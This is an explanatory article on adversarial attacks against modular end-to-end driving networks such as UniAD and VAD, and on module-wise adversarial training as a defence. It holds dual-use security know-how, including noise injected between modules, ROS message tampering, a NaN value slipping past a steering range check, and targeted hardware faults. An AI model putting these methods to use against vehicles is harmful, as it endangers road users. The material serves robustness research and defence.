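# Defending modular autonomous driving pipelines against internal perturbations: adversarial training at the interfaces between modules and its limits

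## Modules, interfaces and adversarial noise

An autonomous driving system turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Engineers usually divide the job into stages. Perception finds the road and the other road users, prediction estimates where those road users will go next, planning chooses a path for the car (the "ego vehicle"), and control makes the car follow that path. Each stage has one or more modules, which are parts of the system with their own tasks. A module that is a neural network also has its own training loss, the number that training minimizes. An interface is the point where one module's output becomes another module's input.

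Errors pass between modules as easily as correct data does. Most have accidental causes, such as fog, a dirty lens or an odd-looking trailer. Adversarial noise is a small change computed, often from the model's own parameters, to do as much harm as possible. Researchers have mostly added such noise to camera images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attack End-to-End Autonomous Driving through Module-Wise Noise*, say they were the first to also add it at the interfaces between a driving network's modules. Such a change to data already inside the system is an internal perturbation.

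### One camera frame through the pipeline

Much of the research on these systems uses nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives in which six cameras cover the car's surroundings. The example here is one moment from such a drive, processed by a system whose modules were built by separate teams.

The perception module turns the six images into a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a size, a heading and a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a tracker gives it an identity that persists from frame to frame. The prediction module takes these boxes and a high-definition map (a detailed survey of lanes and road edges made in advance) and returns a few possible future paths for each road user. The planner combines the paths with a navigation command such as "turn left" and outputs waypoints, the positions the car should occupy over the next few seconds. A controller converts the waypoints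 into steering angle, throttle and brake. According to *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026), planned paths that are inconsistent over time can destabilise the control input, even if each path looks reasonable by itself.

If perception places a parked van half a metre too far into the lane, the planner has no image to check the position against, so it swerves or brakes unnecessarily. The main objection to separately built modules in *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is that the planner cannot access the sensor data and so can neither notice nor repair a perception error. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adds that information is lost at each handover and that each module is trained towards its own target, but concedes that separate modules make development easier across teams. Separate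 modules also have interfaces that people can read, and a simple rule can catch physically impossible outputs, such as a box that jumps ten metres between two frames.

### Learned vectors in place of boxes

A modular end-to-end model keeps distinct modules but trains them together, and mostly passes learned feature vectors between them. Hu and colleagues' UniAD is the standard example. Its first stage converts camera images into bird's-eye-view features, a grid of vectors laid out as if seen from above. Later stages use *queries*, vectors that each represent one thing in the scene, such as a car or a lane. A query collects information from other vectors through attention, a learned weighting of how relevant each vector is to the query.

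The tracking module produces one query for each road user and one for the ego vehicle. The mapping module produces queries for lanes, dividers and crossings. The motion module reads both sets, forecasts several paths for every agent at once and updates the ego-vehicle query. An occupancy module predicts which grid cells other road users will fill. The planner combines the ego-vehicle query with the navigation command, reads the bird's-eye-view features again and outputs waypoints. A final optimisation step, used only at inference, pushes the waypoints away from cells the occupancy module has marked as filled.

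VAD, the model of Jiang and colleagues, has fewer modules than UniAD. *VLP* (2024), which builds on both networks, counts four after the bird's-eye-view stage in VAD and five in UniAD. VAD has no occupancy grid. It represents road users and map elements as agent queries and map queries, and an ego query gathers information first from the agents and then from the map. A small planning network computes waypoints from the result, the navigation command and, optionally, the *ego status* (the car's own speed, acceleration and turning). During training, three extra penalties discourage paths that come too close to other vehicles, come too close to road edges or deviate from the lane direction.

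| Handover | Separately built modules | UniAD | VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception to prediction | Boxes, tracks, high-definition map | Track queries, map queries, bird's-eye-view features | Agent queries, map queries |
| Prediction to planning | Possible paths of each road user | Ego-vehicle query, bird's-eye-view features, occupancy map | Agent and map queries, with estimated positions |
| Planning to control | Waypoints | Waypoints | Waypoints |

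Both networks still decode boxes, maps and paths, because each module's loss is computed on these outputs, and an engineer can inspect them. But the next module works largely from the vectors, which is a real change in input for the prediction module. According to the supplement to the UniAD paper, *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), developers normally build a motion forecaster independently and feed it boxes and high-definition maps, which are often human-made annotations that a car on the road doesn't have.

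Joint training seems to help. When Hu and colleagues trained a planner with no intermediate tasks, its path deviated from the human driver's by 1.131 m on average and 0.773% of its plans collided. With all five modules, the figures fell to 1.004 m and 0.430%. They also argue that queries reduce the effect of accumulated errors, and they show a case in which the planned path stays reasonable although tracking missed an object. Because that case is hand-picked and the error was accidental, it is weak evidence about noise that an attacker computes to disrupt the queries.

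In the third design, a single network replaces the modules and maps images to a path or directly to steering. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes early networks of this type as hard to interpret and train. They have hidden layers but no interfaces in the sense used here, because no layer has its own driving task. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats UniAD as the turning point at which the field began to organise perception and prediction around the final plan.

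### Perturbations and budgets

Write x for the data at some point in the system, an image or a feature vector, and δ for the change that an attacker adds, so that the next module receives x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed. To measure size one needs a norm, and three are common:

$$\|\delta\|_1=\sum_i|\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

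For δ = (0.3, −0.4), the ℓ1 norm is 0.7, the ℓ2 norm is 0.5 and the ℓ∞ norm is 0.4. An ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every entry by up to ε at once, so the total change can be large in a long vector. If each of 256 entries changes by 0.1, the ℓ∞ norm is still 0.1, but the ℓ2 norm is 1.6 and the ℓ1 norm is 25.6. A budget therefore means very little unless its norm is stated.

It is also hard to say whether an attack on the learned vectors passed between modules is "small". Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave the image attacks in their comparison a budget of 8, presumably on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, and anyone can look at such an image and judge whether the change is visible. A half-metre shift in a box also has a clear meaning, but a shift of 0.1 in the fortieth entry of a track query does not.

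The attacker's access matters as much as the noise budget. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box from black-box attackers. A white-box attacker has the model's gradients and can add noise at any module's input. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, computes noise on a substitute model with the same architecture, and can alter only the camera images. Internal perturbations therefore require white-box access, at least in this line of work.

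### Computing the noise: FGSM and PGD

Training a network means changing its parameters θ so that the loss L falls. An attack runs the same machinery the other way. It holds θ fixed and changes the input so that the loss rises. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each entry of the input, the direction and rate at which the loss grows. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Zhang and colleagues credit to Goodfellow and colleagues, keeps only the sign of each entry and takes one full-sized step:

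$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(y,f_\theta(x))\right)$$

Here y is the correct output and f is the model. Suppose a toy planner takes two numbers and outputs a sideways position in metres, f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂. For the input (1.0, 0.5), the output is 2.0. The correct output is 1.8, so the squared-error loss is L = 0.2² = 0.04. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is 2 × 0.2 × (3, −2) = (1.2, −0.8), with signs (+1, −1). For ε = 0.1, the attacked input is therefore (1.1, 0.4), which raises the output to 2.5 and the loss to 0.49, about twelve times as large.

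If an arbitrary perturbation of the same size adds 0.1 to both numbers, the two effects partly cancel, so the output is 2.1 and the loss is only 0.09. FGSM does more damage because it chooses the sign of each change so that all the effects add. The difference is modest with two entries but can be enormous in an image with millions, which is why robustness to random noise is weak evidence of robustness to an attack.

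Real networks are not linear, and the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Zhang and colleagues credit to Madry and colleagues, therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each. In the version of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, with k steps and noise N at a given interface, the update is

$$N^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\left(N^t+\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_N L_{adv})\right)$$

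where L_adv is the loss that the attacker wants to raise, and Π is the projection: any noise that has left the budget returns to the nearest allowed value. They use ten steps of about 0.32ε each, so the noise could travel more than three times the budget if the projection did not hold it back. With k = 1 and a start from zero noise, the formula reduces to FGSM.

PGD usually starts from random noise within the budget, and it can get stuck. If it starts from (0.9, 0.6) in the toy case, the output is 1.5, which is too low. The gradient step lowers the output further, and the projection returns the input to the same corner. The attack ends with a loss of 0.09 and misses the loss of 0.49 on the other side, where the output is too high. The loss that an attack reaches is therefore a lower limit on the harm possible within the budget, and a failed attack is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

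### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training procedure. The goal, as Zhang and colleagues set it out for N training examples, is to make the average of the worst-case losses m₁ to m_N as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{m_1(\theta)+\dots+m_N(\theta)}{N} \qquad\text{where}\qquad m_i(\theta)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\left(y_i,\,f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\right)$$

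The inner loop takes an example, freezes the parameters and searches for the noise within the budget that maximizes the loss, in practice with FGSM or a few steps of PGD. The outer loop then freezes the noise and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered example. Because that noise was chosen for the old parameters, the inner loop has to search again on the next batch. In Zhang and colleagues' method, δ contains separate noise for the input of every module.

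Running ten PGD steps in the inner loop slows training because it adds ten forward and backward passes through the network for each ordinary one. The training covers only the norm, budget and injection points that the inner loop searched, and its effectiveness depends on how closely the attack approximated the maximum loss. The objective also doesn't reward accuracy on unaltered inputs unless the developer includes them in training.

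### Measuring the damage

The most common score for a planner is the planning L2 error, the average distance in metres between the planned path and the path the human driver took, usually measured over three seconds. For UniAD, Hu and colleagues report errors of 0.48 m after one second, 0.96 m after two and 1.65 m after three, an average of 1.03 m. Jiang and colleagues report an average of 0.72 m for VAD.

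Papers score predictions about other road users in nearly the same way. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between a predicted path and the actual one, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last point. Since a motion module outputs several candidate paths, papers often score only the best one and report the results as minADE and minFDE. UniAD reaches a minADE of 0.71 m and a minFDE of 1.02 m, compared with 2.13 m and 4.01 m for a baseline that assumes all road users keep their current velocity.

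The collision rate is the share of planned positions that overlap with another road user in the recording. UniAD's own paper reports 0.31%. This rate and the other usual scores ignore planned paths that hit the road's edge. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) switched on UniAD's final optimisation step, which avoids occupied cells. The collision rate fell from 0.62% to 0.51%, but the rate at which planned paths hit the road's edge rose from 1.72% to 7.83%.

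Without that step, UniAD's collision rate is 0.62%, twice what its own paper reports with it. The L2 figures also vary. Li and colleagues measured 0.66 m for the released UniAD model, while Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured 1.09 m before any attack. Evaluation code and model versions differ between papers, so a defence's gain is meaningful only relative to the baseline in the same paper.

All of these are open-loop measures. They score the system's output on recorded data, so its plans don't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the system drives, so if it drifts left, the next camera image shows the road from further left and it must respond to that. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that open-loop tests cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover.

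Closed-loop tests mostly run in CARLA, an open driving simulator, and their main result is the driving score. Each route's score is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty factor for every infraction, and the driving score is the average over all routes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 33.6. The scoring rules also vary. The model Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 if slow driving is penalized as an infraction and 73.86 under a more lenient protocol. Repeated runs of the same model differ by about five points, so a gain of that size in a single run may be due to chance.

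### How badly L2 error predicts driving

The evidence suggests that a low L2 error in open-loop tests does not ensure good driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues, citing earlier work by Dauner and colleagues, report that the best open-loop method in a 2023 competition on the nuPlan benchmark drove poorly once it was in control. In Wang, Jiang and colleagues' own comparison of seven newer models, UniAD had the lowest L2 error (0.73 m) but the second-worst driving score (37.72). Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score (65.89) with an L2 error of 0.92 m.

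The reported rank correlation between L2 error and driving score is −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always goes with better driving. Recomputing it from the seven pairs in the paper's table gives about −0.14. With so few models, neither value is distinguishable from zero, and removing the oldest model, TCP, turns the correlation positive, at roughly 0.37. The seven models also differ in size, training data and method, which makes them harder to compare. The link may be stronger within a single family of architectures. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite work from Waymo, the robotaxi company, that found a regular relationship between open-loop loss and closed-loop failures within one such family. This matters for tests of a defence because they usually compare a model with a hardened copy of itself. But the Waymo result concerns growing data and computing power, and it is an open question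 whether it also holds for models under attack.

Some open-loop scores correlate better with the driving score. NAVSIM is a benchmark that checks whether a four-second plan avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes progress along the route. Across eight models, its combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. The correlation was 0.45 for the collision component alone and 0.83 for progress. Overcautious cars lose points in the simulator for driving too slowly.

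Li and colleagues' results are a bigger problem for anyone who tests robustness on nuScenes. They trained a small network that receives only the ego status and the driving command, with no camera images. Its L2 error was 0.35 m, against 0.37 m for the version of VAD whose planner also reads the ego status. Part of the reason is that 73.9% of the data is driving straight ahead, so continuing as before is usually right. When they gave VAD blank images, its detection score fell to zero, but its planning error rose only to 0.46 m.

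An attack on the images of such a model could severely degrade perception but barely change the L2 error. The model would look robust because its planner makes little use of the cameras and relies mainly on the ego status. When Li and colleagues left the images intact and halved the speed value, the error rose to 3.19 m.

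## How noise at an interface becomes a planning error

Noise at an interface does harm only if it changes where the car goes, which depends on how the later modules process it. Suppose three modules run in sequence, and each multiplies any change in its input by at most a fixed factor, its *gain*. If the gains are 2, 3 and 1.5 (invented numbers), noise of 0.1 at the first input grows to at most 0.2 after the first module, 0.6 after the second and 0.9 after the third.

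If an attacker adds 0.1 at all three inputs, the noise at the second input contributes up to 0.1 × 3 × 1.5 = 0.45 and the noise at the third up to 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. The output error is then at most 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.15 = 1.5. For n modules with gains g₁ to gₙ and noise εᵢ at input i, the general bound is

$$\text{output error}\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i\,(g_i\times g_{i+1}\times\dots\times g_n)$$

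In this chain, noise at the first input can do six times as much harm as the same noise at the last, but that ratio depends on the modules' gains. If the second module had a gain of 0.3 instead of 3, the first input would contribute only 0.09, while the last would still contribute 0.15. The total of 1.5 also requires all three contributions to push the output in the same direction. An attacker can arrange this, but it rarely happens when the noise at each input is accidental and independent.

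### What the linear picture omits

A real module's gain depends on its input. A detector that keeps boxes scoring above 0.5 will drop a car whose score slips from 0.51 to 0.49 but keep one whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Errors can also reach the plan by more than one route. UniAD's planner receives bird's-eye-view features both directly and through other modules, so an error in those features reaches the plan both ways. A tracker can carry a mistake into later frames, though each new image is also a chance to correct it. Some planners and controllers have rules or feedback that reduce the error.

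In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) tested how much the type of error matters. They simulated cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights and altered the information that perception sends to the planning and control software. They ran 8,695 normal simulations and 9,661 with injected errors. Missed objects, blind regions, phantom objects, delays and angular drift all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift did not, although it reduced the distance to the nearest vehicle. A car can lose part of its safety margin many times without hitting anything, so the size of an upstream error does not reliably predict its consequences.

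In the work-in-progress paper *WIP*, Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021) followed one error through every stage of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. OpenPilot's perception network outputs the two lane lines, a confidence score for each and a suggested driving path. The planner combines these, staying near the middle of the lane when confidence is high and relying more on the suggested path when confidence is low. A controller then computes the steering angle.

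In simulation, Liang and colleagues placed a patch on the road with a pattern computed to mislead the network. Before the car reached the patch or began to drift, the confidence scores dropped and the suggested path bent left, towards the opposite lane. Because confidence was low, the planner gave that path most of the weight. The controller followed the biased plan, and the car strayed more than a metre sideways into the opposite lane. When the attacker could alter only 10% of the patch's pixels, the car stayed in its lane, but at 30% it drove off the road. In the terms of the toy chain, the patch both added noise and raised the planner's gain for that noise.

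Learned queries can transmit errors in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues show a scene in which UniAD, under attack, wrongly forecasts that many parked cars will move. The planner steers around this predicted traffic and plans a path into a stationary vehicle on the left. They picked the scene as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

### The module-wise attack on UniAD

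Wang and colleagues measured the damage from an attack that adds noise at several interfaces at once. The attack perturbs the camera images, the tracking features of other road users, the map features, the motion features that describe where those road users will go, and the ego-vehicle query. The researchers left out the occupancy map because UniAD uses it only in the final optimisation step, through which no gradient can pass.

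Each step of the ten-step version of PGD runs the whole network with all five perturbations in place, adds up the losses of the tracking, mapping, motion, occupancy and planning modules, and subtracts a penalty for large noise. The gradient of this total updates all five perturbations together. Noise on the map features can therefore change in ways that raise the planning loss, even if the map gets no worse.

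Two attacks used for comparison alter only the images. One computes noise for each image separately, and the other applies the same pattern to every image. All the results come from the nuScenes validation set, so they are open-loop.

| Measure | No attack | Same pattern on all images | Noise computed per image | Module-wise noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking recall | 0.449 | 0.095 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
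| Lane overlap with true map | 31.17% | 19.96% | 17.34% | 15.27% |
| Motion minADE | 0.733 m | 1.119 m | 1.424 m | 2.985 m |
| Planning L2 error | 1.09 m | 1.31 m | 2.90 m | 5.37 m |
| Collision rate | 0.32% | 0.45% | 2.27% | 4.33% |

The module-wise attack raised the planning error to almost five times its normal value and the collision rate to more than thirteen times. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from module to module. Their results are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because noise on the ego-vehicle query goes almost straight into the planner and could ruin the plan without any accumulation. A run with noise at a single interface would distinguish the two explanations, but they don't report one.

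In the tracking row, using the same noise pattern on all images cut recall from 0.449 to 0.095, so the tracker missed nearly everything, yet the planning error rose by only 0.22 m. Per-image noise cut recall only slightly further but raised the planning error by 1.81 m. Like VAD with blank images, UniAD can apparently lose most of its information about other traffic and still plan a path close to the recorded one. The larger errors seem to require noise that actively misleads the planner.

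The last two columns compare unequal attacks, so they don't show that interfaces are more vulnerable than images. The module-wise attacker alters the images and also adds noise at four other places, so it would probably do more damage. Wang and colleagues adapted the image attacks from work on much simpler driving networks, and those attacks may work poorly against UniAD. The paper also states no separate noise budget for the features, only the weights of the penalty on large noise. A fair comparison would use the same loss and number of steps for both attackers, and include a run with clean images and noise only at the interfaces.

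The 5.37 m figure is probably not the worst case. Zhang and colleagues injected noise at every module, with a budget of 0.2 per module and five steps, and compared three targets for the noise. Targeting the planning loss alone damaged the plan most. Targeting the summed losses, as in the attack of Wang and colleagues, did less damage, and targeting the loss of the module nearest each perturbation did the least.

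### Who could write to an interface?

One objection is that nobody would attack a car this way. The attacker would need to change numbers in the processor's memory while the network runs, and complete ten forward and backward passes before the car acts on the frame. The attack's losses also compare each output with the correct answer, which is available for a recorded dataset but not for a car on the road, though an attacker might substitute the model's own undisturbed output. Anyone who could change the memory this way could presumably overwrite the waypoints or the steering command directly.

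*Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) describes an attack of this simpler kind on OpenPilot. Malicious software subscribes to the system's internal messages and works out quantities such as the time gap to the car ahead. When the situation is dangerous enough, it corrupts the gas, brake or steering command on the way to the actuators. It keeps the false values within the limits that OpenPilot checks, so even an attacker who needs stealth has no reason to prefer noise at an interface.

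The objection is strong for the attacker that Wang and colleagues describe but weaker for internal perturbations in general, because altered images, tampered messages and hardware faults can all put wrong data at an interface without anyone having full control of the computer. The evidence for these three causes differs a lot.

The road patch of Liang and colleagues required no access to the car's software. The patch altered the images that the perception network received, and the network passed the resulting error to the planner. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reports that OpenPilot had accidents in every simulation of such attacks without additional safety mechanisms, although in one scenario it crashed even without an attack.

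This is the most realistic source of harmful noise at an interface, but it can produce only feature changes that some image would cause. An attacker who writes to the features directly can also choose combinations of values that no image would produce. For an attacker who can only change the scene, the 2.90 m from per-image noise is a better guide than the 5.37 m, though even that noise requires control over every pixel of all six cameras.

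**Tampered messages.** Separately built modules usually run as separate programs that exchange messages through middleware, most often the Robot Operating System (ROS). A module publishes messages on a named topic, and other modules subscribe to it. According to *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (2024), the original ROS does not authenticate messages or new participants, so an attacker on the network can record messages and replay them later. Its successor, ROS 2, has optional security. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026), a study of the open-source driving software Autoware, notes that unless someone sets it up, anyone with access to the transport layer may publish to topics. But such an intruder could also publish false control commands, so the earlier objection applies here too.

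The case for treating interface tampering as a threat is stronger when a system's security is switched on. *AVGuardian* (Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker fully controls one module of Baidu's Apollo driving software, such as the driver for the satellite-positioning receiver, and that a secured version of ROS enforces every module's permissions. This attacker cannot send a steering command, because the positioning driver has no permission to publish one, and can influence the car only by putting false data in the messages that the positioning driver may publish.

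Permissions apply to whole messages, which can have dozens of fields, so a module that only needs to copy a field is often also allowed to change it. In Apollo, for example, one part of the positioning driver copies the car's location into a message about coordinate frames. Hong and colleagues exploited excess permissions of this kind to make the car lose sight of the vehicle in front and crash into it. Their code analysis found 581 excess permissions in Apollo, 61 for publishing and 520 only for reading. Baidu's developers confirmed that the attacks were valid under the stated assumptions. Checking permissions for each field would block this kind of attack. In the researchers' prototype, these checks delayed Apollo's control decisions by about 8 milliseconds.

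Encryption and signatures alone don't keep false messages from passing between modules. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), a study of robots, describes an attacker who runs code alongside a ROS 2 application and changes its messages just before publication. The security layer then authenticates and delivers the false messages.

The tampered messages are unlike the small, gradient-based noise in the UniAD experiments. They contain positions, images and joint angles, and the attacker can make the false values as large as they like. Some of the values are not numbers. Haque and colleagues give the example of a steering limit that checks whether a value is too high or too low. "Not a number" (NaN) passes both checks, because every such comparison with it is false, and it reaches the actuator. UniAD's queries also wouldn't normally pass through the middleware, because UniAD is a single network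 and its queries stay in the processor's memory. Features that a car receives from other vehicles are an exception.

**Hardware faults.** Radiation or a marginal circuit can flip a bit in a processor, and the wrong value may then spread through the software. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested this in simulation on driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. The tests began with 2,400 runs of NVIDIA's system, each with a random fault in the graphics processor. The fault silently changed the commands to the car in 1.9% of runs and crashed or froze the software in 7.35%. No run led to a safety violation, but a software crash is harmless only if a backup takes over.

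Jha and colleagues then corrupted the outputs of modules directly, for example by deleting an obstacle or setting the throttle to its maximum. A single random corruption never created a hazard. They explain that the system recomputes everything many times a second, so a wrong value soon disappears. Filters that combine sensor readings over time also dilute it, and the controller smooths sudden changes in the commands. Longer faults were more dangerous. In one run, 30 consecutive frames of full throttle came so late in the drive that the car could not brake in time.

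Single faults became dangerous when Jha and colleagues chose them deliberately. They fitted a statistical model of how errors spread through Apollo and used it to search three simulated city drives, each with 98,400 possible faults. The model selected 561, or about 0.2% of the total, and 460 of these created a hazard when injected. They were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 scenes, such as the moment when a pedestrian first appears or the car starts to brake. The throttle command accounted for 24% of the selected faults and the class of an obstacle for 15%. Like adversarial noise, the harmful faults depended on place and time, whereas nearly all random errors fade out.

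Such a fault very rarely occurs by chance, so hardware faults are a weak argument for defending against worst-case noise. They are a better argument for testing at interfaces, which engineers still do. *FaultGene* (2026) describes injecting bit flips into the processors of a driving computer connected to a simulator, so that the errors spread through later calculations. The size of a flipped value depends on which bit flips. In a standard 32-bit number, one flip can turn 0.5 into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. A simple range check would catch that value, but training with noise of up to 0.1 gives no assurance against it.

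## Adversarial training with noise at every interface

Range checks catch extreme values, such as those caused by a flipped high-order bit, and per-field permissions stop some tampering. Neither helps against an attacker who computes a shift of 0.1 in a feature vector to ruin the plan. The most direct defence is adversarial training with such noise at every interface. Zhang and colleagues applied this to UniAD and VAD in September 2024, in a method they called Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training (MA2T). By then, researchers in image classification had been adding noise to hidden layers for seven years. Their results help explain MA2T's design and cast doubt on parts of it.

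### Hidden-layer noise in image classifiers

The hidden layers of an image classifier pass vectors to one another, much as driving modules pass their outputs, so noise can enter between them too. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, add this noise with almost no extra computation, because backpropagation already computes the gradient of the loss at every layer. Their method stores the sign of each gradient and adds it, scaled by ε, to the same layer's activations on the next batch of images. Since the training images come in random order, the stored gradient usually belongs to an image of another class, so it pushes the features towards a wrong answer.

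Layerwise noise was mainly meant to improve accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, it raised the accuracy of a 56-layer network from 91.5% to 94.1%. It also made a smaller network more robust, but less so than training with FGSM noise on the images alone. When test images were attacked with FGSM at ε = 0.1, the undefended network classified 34.7% correctly, the version trained with layerwise noise 68.4%, and the version trained with image noise 77.1%. On clean images, layerwise noise did better than image noise, with 91.2% against 88.7%.

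Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, made robustness the main goal. Two of them, Aishan Liu and Xianglong Liu, later co-wrote the MA2T paper. Their method, ANP, computes the noise on the current batch instead of reusing the last one. It starts with zero noise at every layer and repeats a short cycle k times: run the network forward with the current noise, backpropagate, then update both the parameters and the noise. For layer m, with gradient gₘ, the noise update is

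$$r_m \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,r_m+\frac{\varepsilon}{k}\cdot\frac{g_m}{\|g_m\|}$$

Each cycle shrinks the old noise by a fraction η and adds a step of length ε/k. Finding the gradient for this step requires no extra computation, because noise added directly to a layer has the same gradient as the layer itself. Unlike the standard min-max procedure, ANP updates the parameters while the noise is still growing.

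Liu and colleagues report these accuracies for VGG-16, a 16-layer network, on CIFAR-10. C&W, another white-box attack, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the network's answer.

| Training | Clean images | PGD attack | C&W attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| PGD noise on images | 83.1% | 41.4% | 42.4% |
| Noise in hidden layers (ANP) | 91.7% | 28.9% | 48.1% |

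ANP keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy and does best against C&W, but it is 12.5 points behind image-level training against PGD. Its advantage in clean accuracy also didn't carry over to a harder dataset, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where ANP reached 53.5%, compared with 56.2% for PGD training and 61.7% for the undefended network.

These tests altered the images, so they don't measure protection against noise at the hidden layers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks given ordinary adversarial training still contained sub-networks that were vulnerable to noise at their own inputs. Training on that noise made the whole network more robust and raised its test accuracy. These results are the best argument from the classification literature for training a driving system at its interfaces, because they show that hardening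 the model against altered images doesn't automatically harden the later modules against altered features.

### Which layers should receive the noise?

The classification papers report different but compatible results on this, since one concerns robustness and the other clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that noise in the first four layers of VGG-16 worked best for robustness, and that adding it to more layers did not help further. They explain this with a bound much like the one for the toy chain of modules. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa found that clean accuracy barely moved with noise in the earliest layers alone (89.5%, from a baseline of 89.4%) but rose to 91.3% when the deeper layers received it too.

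*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) is harder to reconcile with MA2T. In its experiments, perturbing a single layer in the middle or later part of the network typically worked best. Perturbing several layers at once brought only a marginal further gain and required more computation during training. If the same held for driving networks, adding noise at one well-chosen interface would give most of the benefit of adding it at all of them.

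Language-model researchers call the same technique latent adversarial training, and they mostly choose the layer and noise budget by trial. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) swept across the network's layers to find one that gave good clean and robust performance. It also trained control models with random noise of the same size, which separates the benefit of computed noise from that of noise in general. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) swept over both the layer and the budget. The best ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for one model, 1.0 for another and 1.5 for a third, so a budget tuned on one network does not transfer reliably to another.

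Some of this work adds noise at several layers at once. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version that perturbs the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24, with 16 PGD steps for each round of noise. This resembles MA2T in structure, but a language model's layers serve one final output, while each UniAD module has its own task and loss.

### MA2T step by step

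With five module losses, a developer has to decide which of them the noise should raise, and how much each should count when the parameters are updated afterwards. MA2T uses the total of all the losses for the noise and lets the weights of the losses change during training. In outline, for one training example, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon_i}\ \sum_{m=1}^{5} w_m\,L_m(\theta;\,\delta_1,\dots,\delta_5)$$

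Here δ₁ to δ₅ are the perturbations at the five injection points, and L₁ to L₅ are the losses for tracking, mapping, motion, occupancy and planning. Every loss can depend on noise from several points, because noise injected early flows into later modules. For UniAD, Zhang and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Load a model that has already gone through ordinary training.
2. Take a batch of recorded driving data and create noise at five points: the camera images and four handovers deeper in the network, including the one from tracking to motion prediction.
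3. Run the whole network with all the noise in place, compute the total loss and use its gradient for one PGD step at every point. Do this five times.
4. Hold the noise fixed and change the parameters so that the weighted loss falls.
5. Every 100 batches, recompute the weights from the recent movement of each module's loss.

Steps 2 and 3 closely resemble the attack that an overlapping group, Wang and colleagues, had published earlier that year.

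Starting from a trained model saves a lot of time. Hardening UniAD takes three epochs (complete passes through the training data), and hardening VAD takes ten. An epoch lasts about a day on eight A800 graphics processors, so UniAD needs roughly 24 processor-days. With five PGD steps, each batch takes about six times as much computation as in ordinary training. The method adds nothing to the network at inference, so it doesn't slow down the finished driving system.

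The budget is 0.8 for the images and 0.1 at each of the four internal points. These numbers are a poor guide to relative strength because they use different scales. A change of 0.8 is less than one brightness level if pixels run from 0 to 255, but could replace almost the whole image if they run from 0 to 1. Similarly, a change of 0.1 in a feature is large if the feature usually varies between −0.2 and 0.2, but tiny if it varies between −20 and 20.

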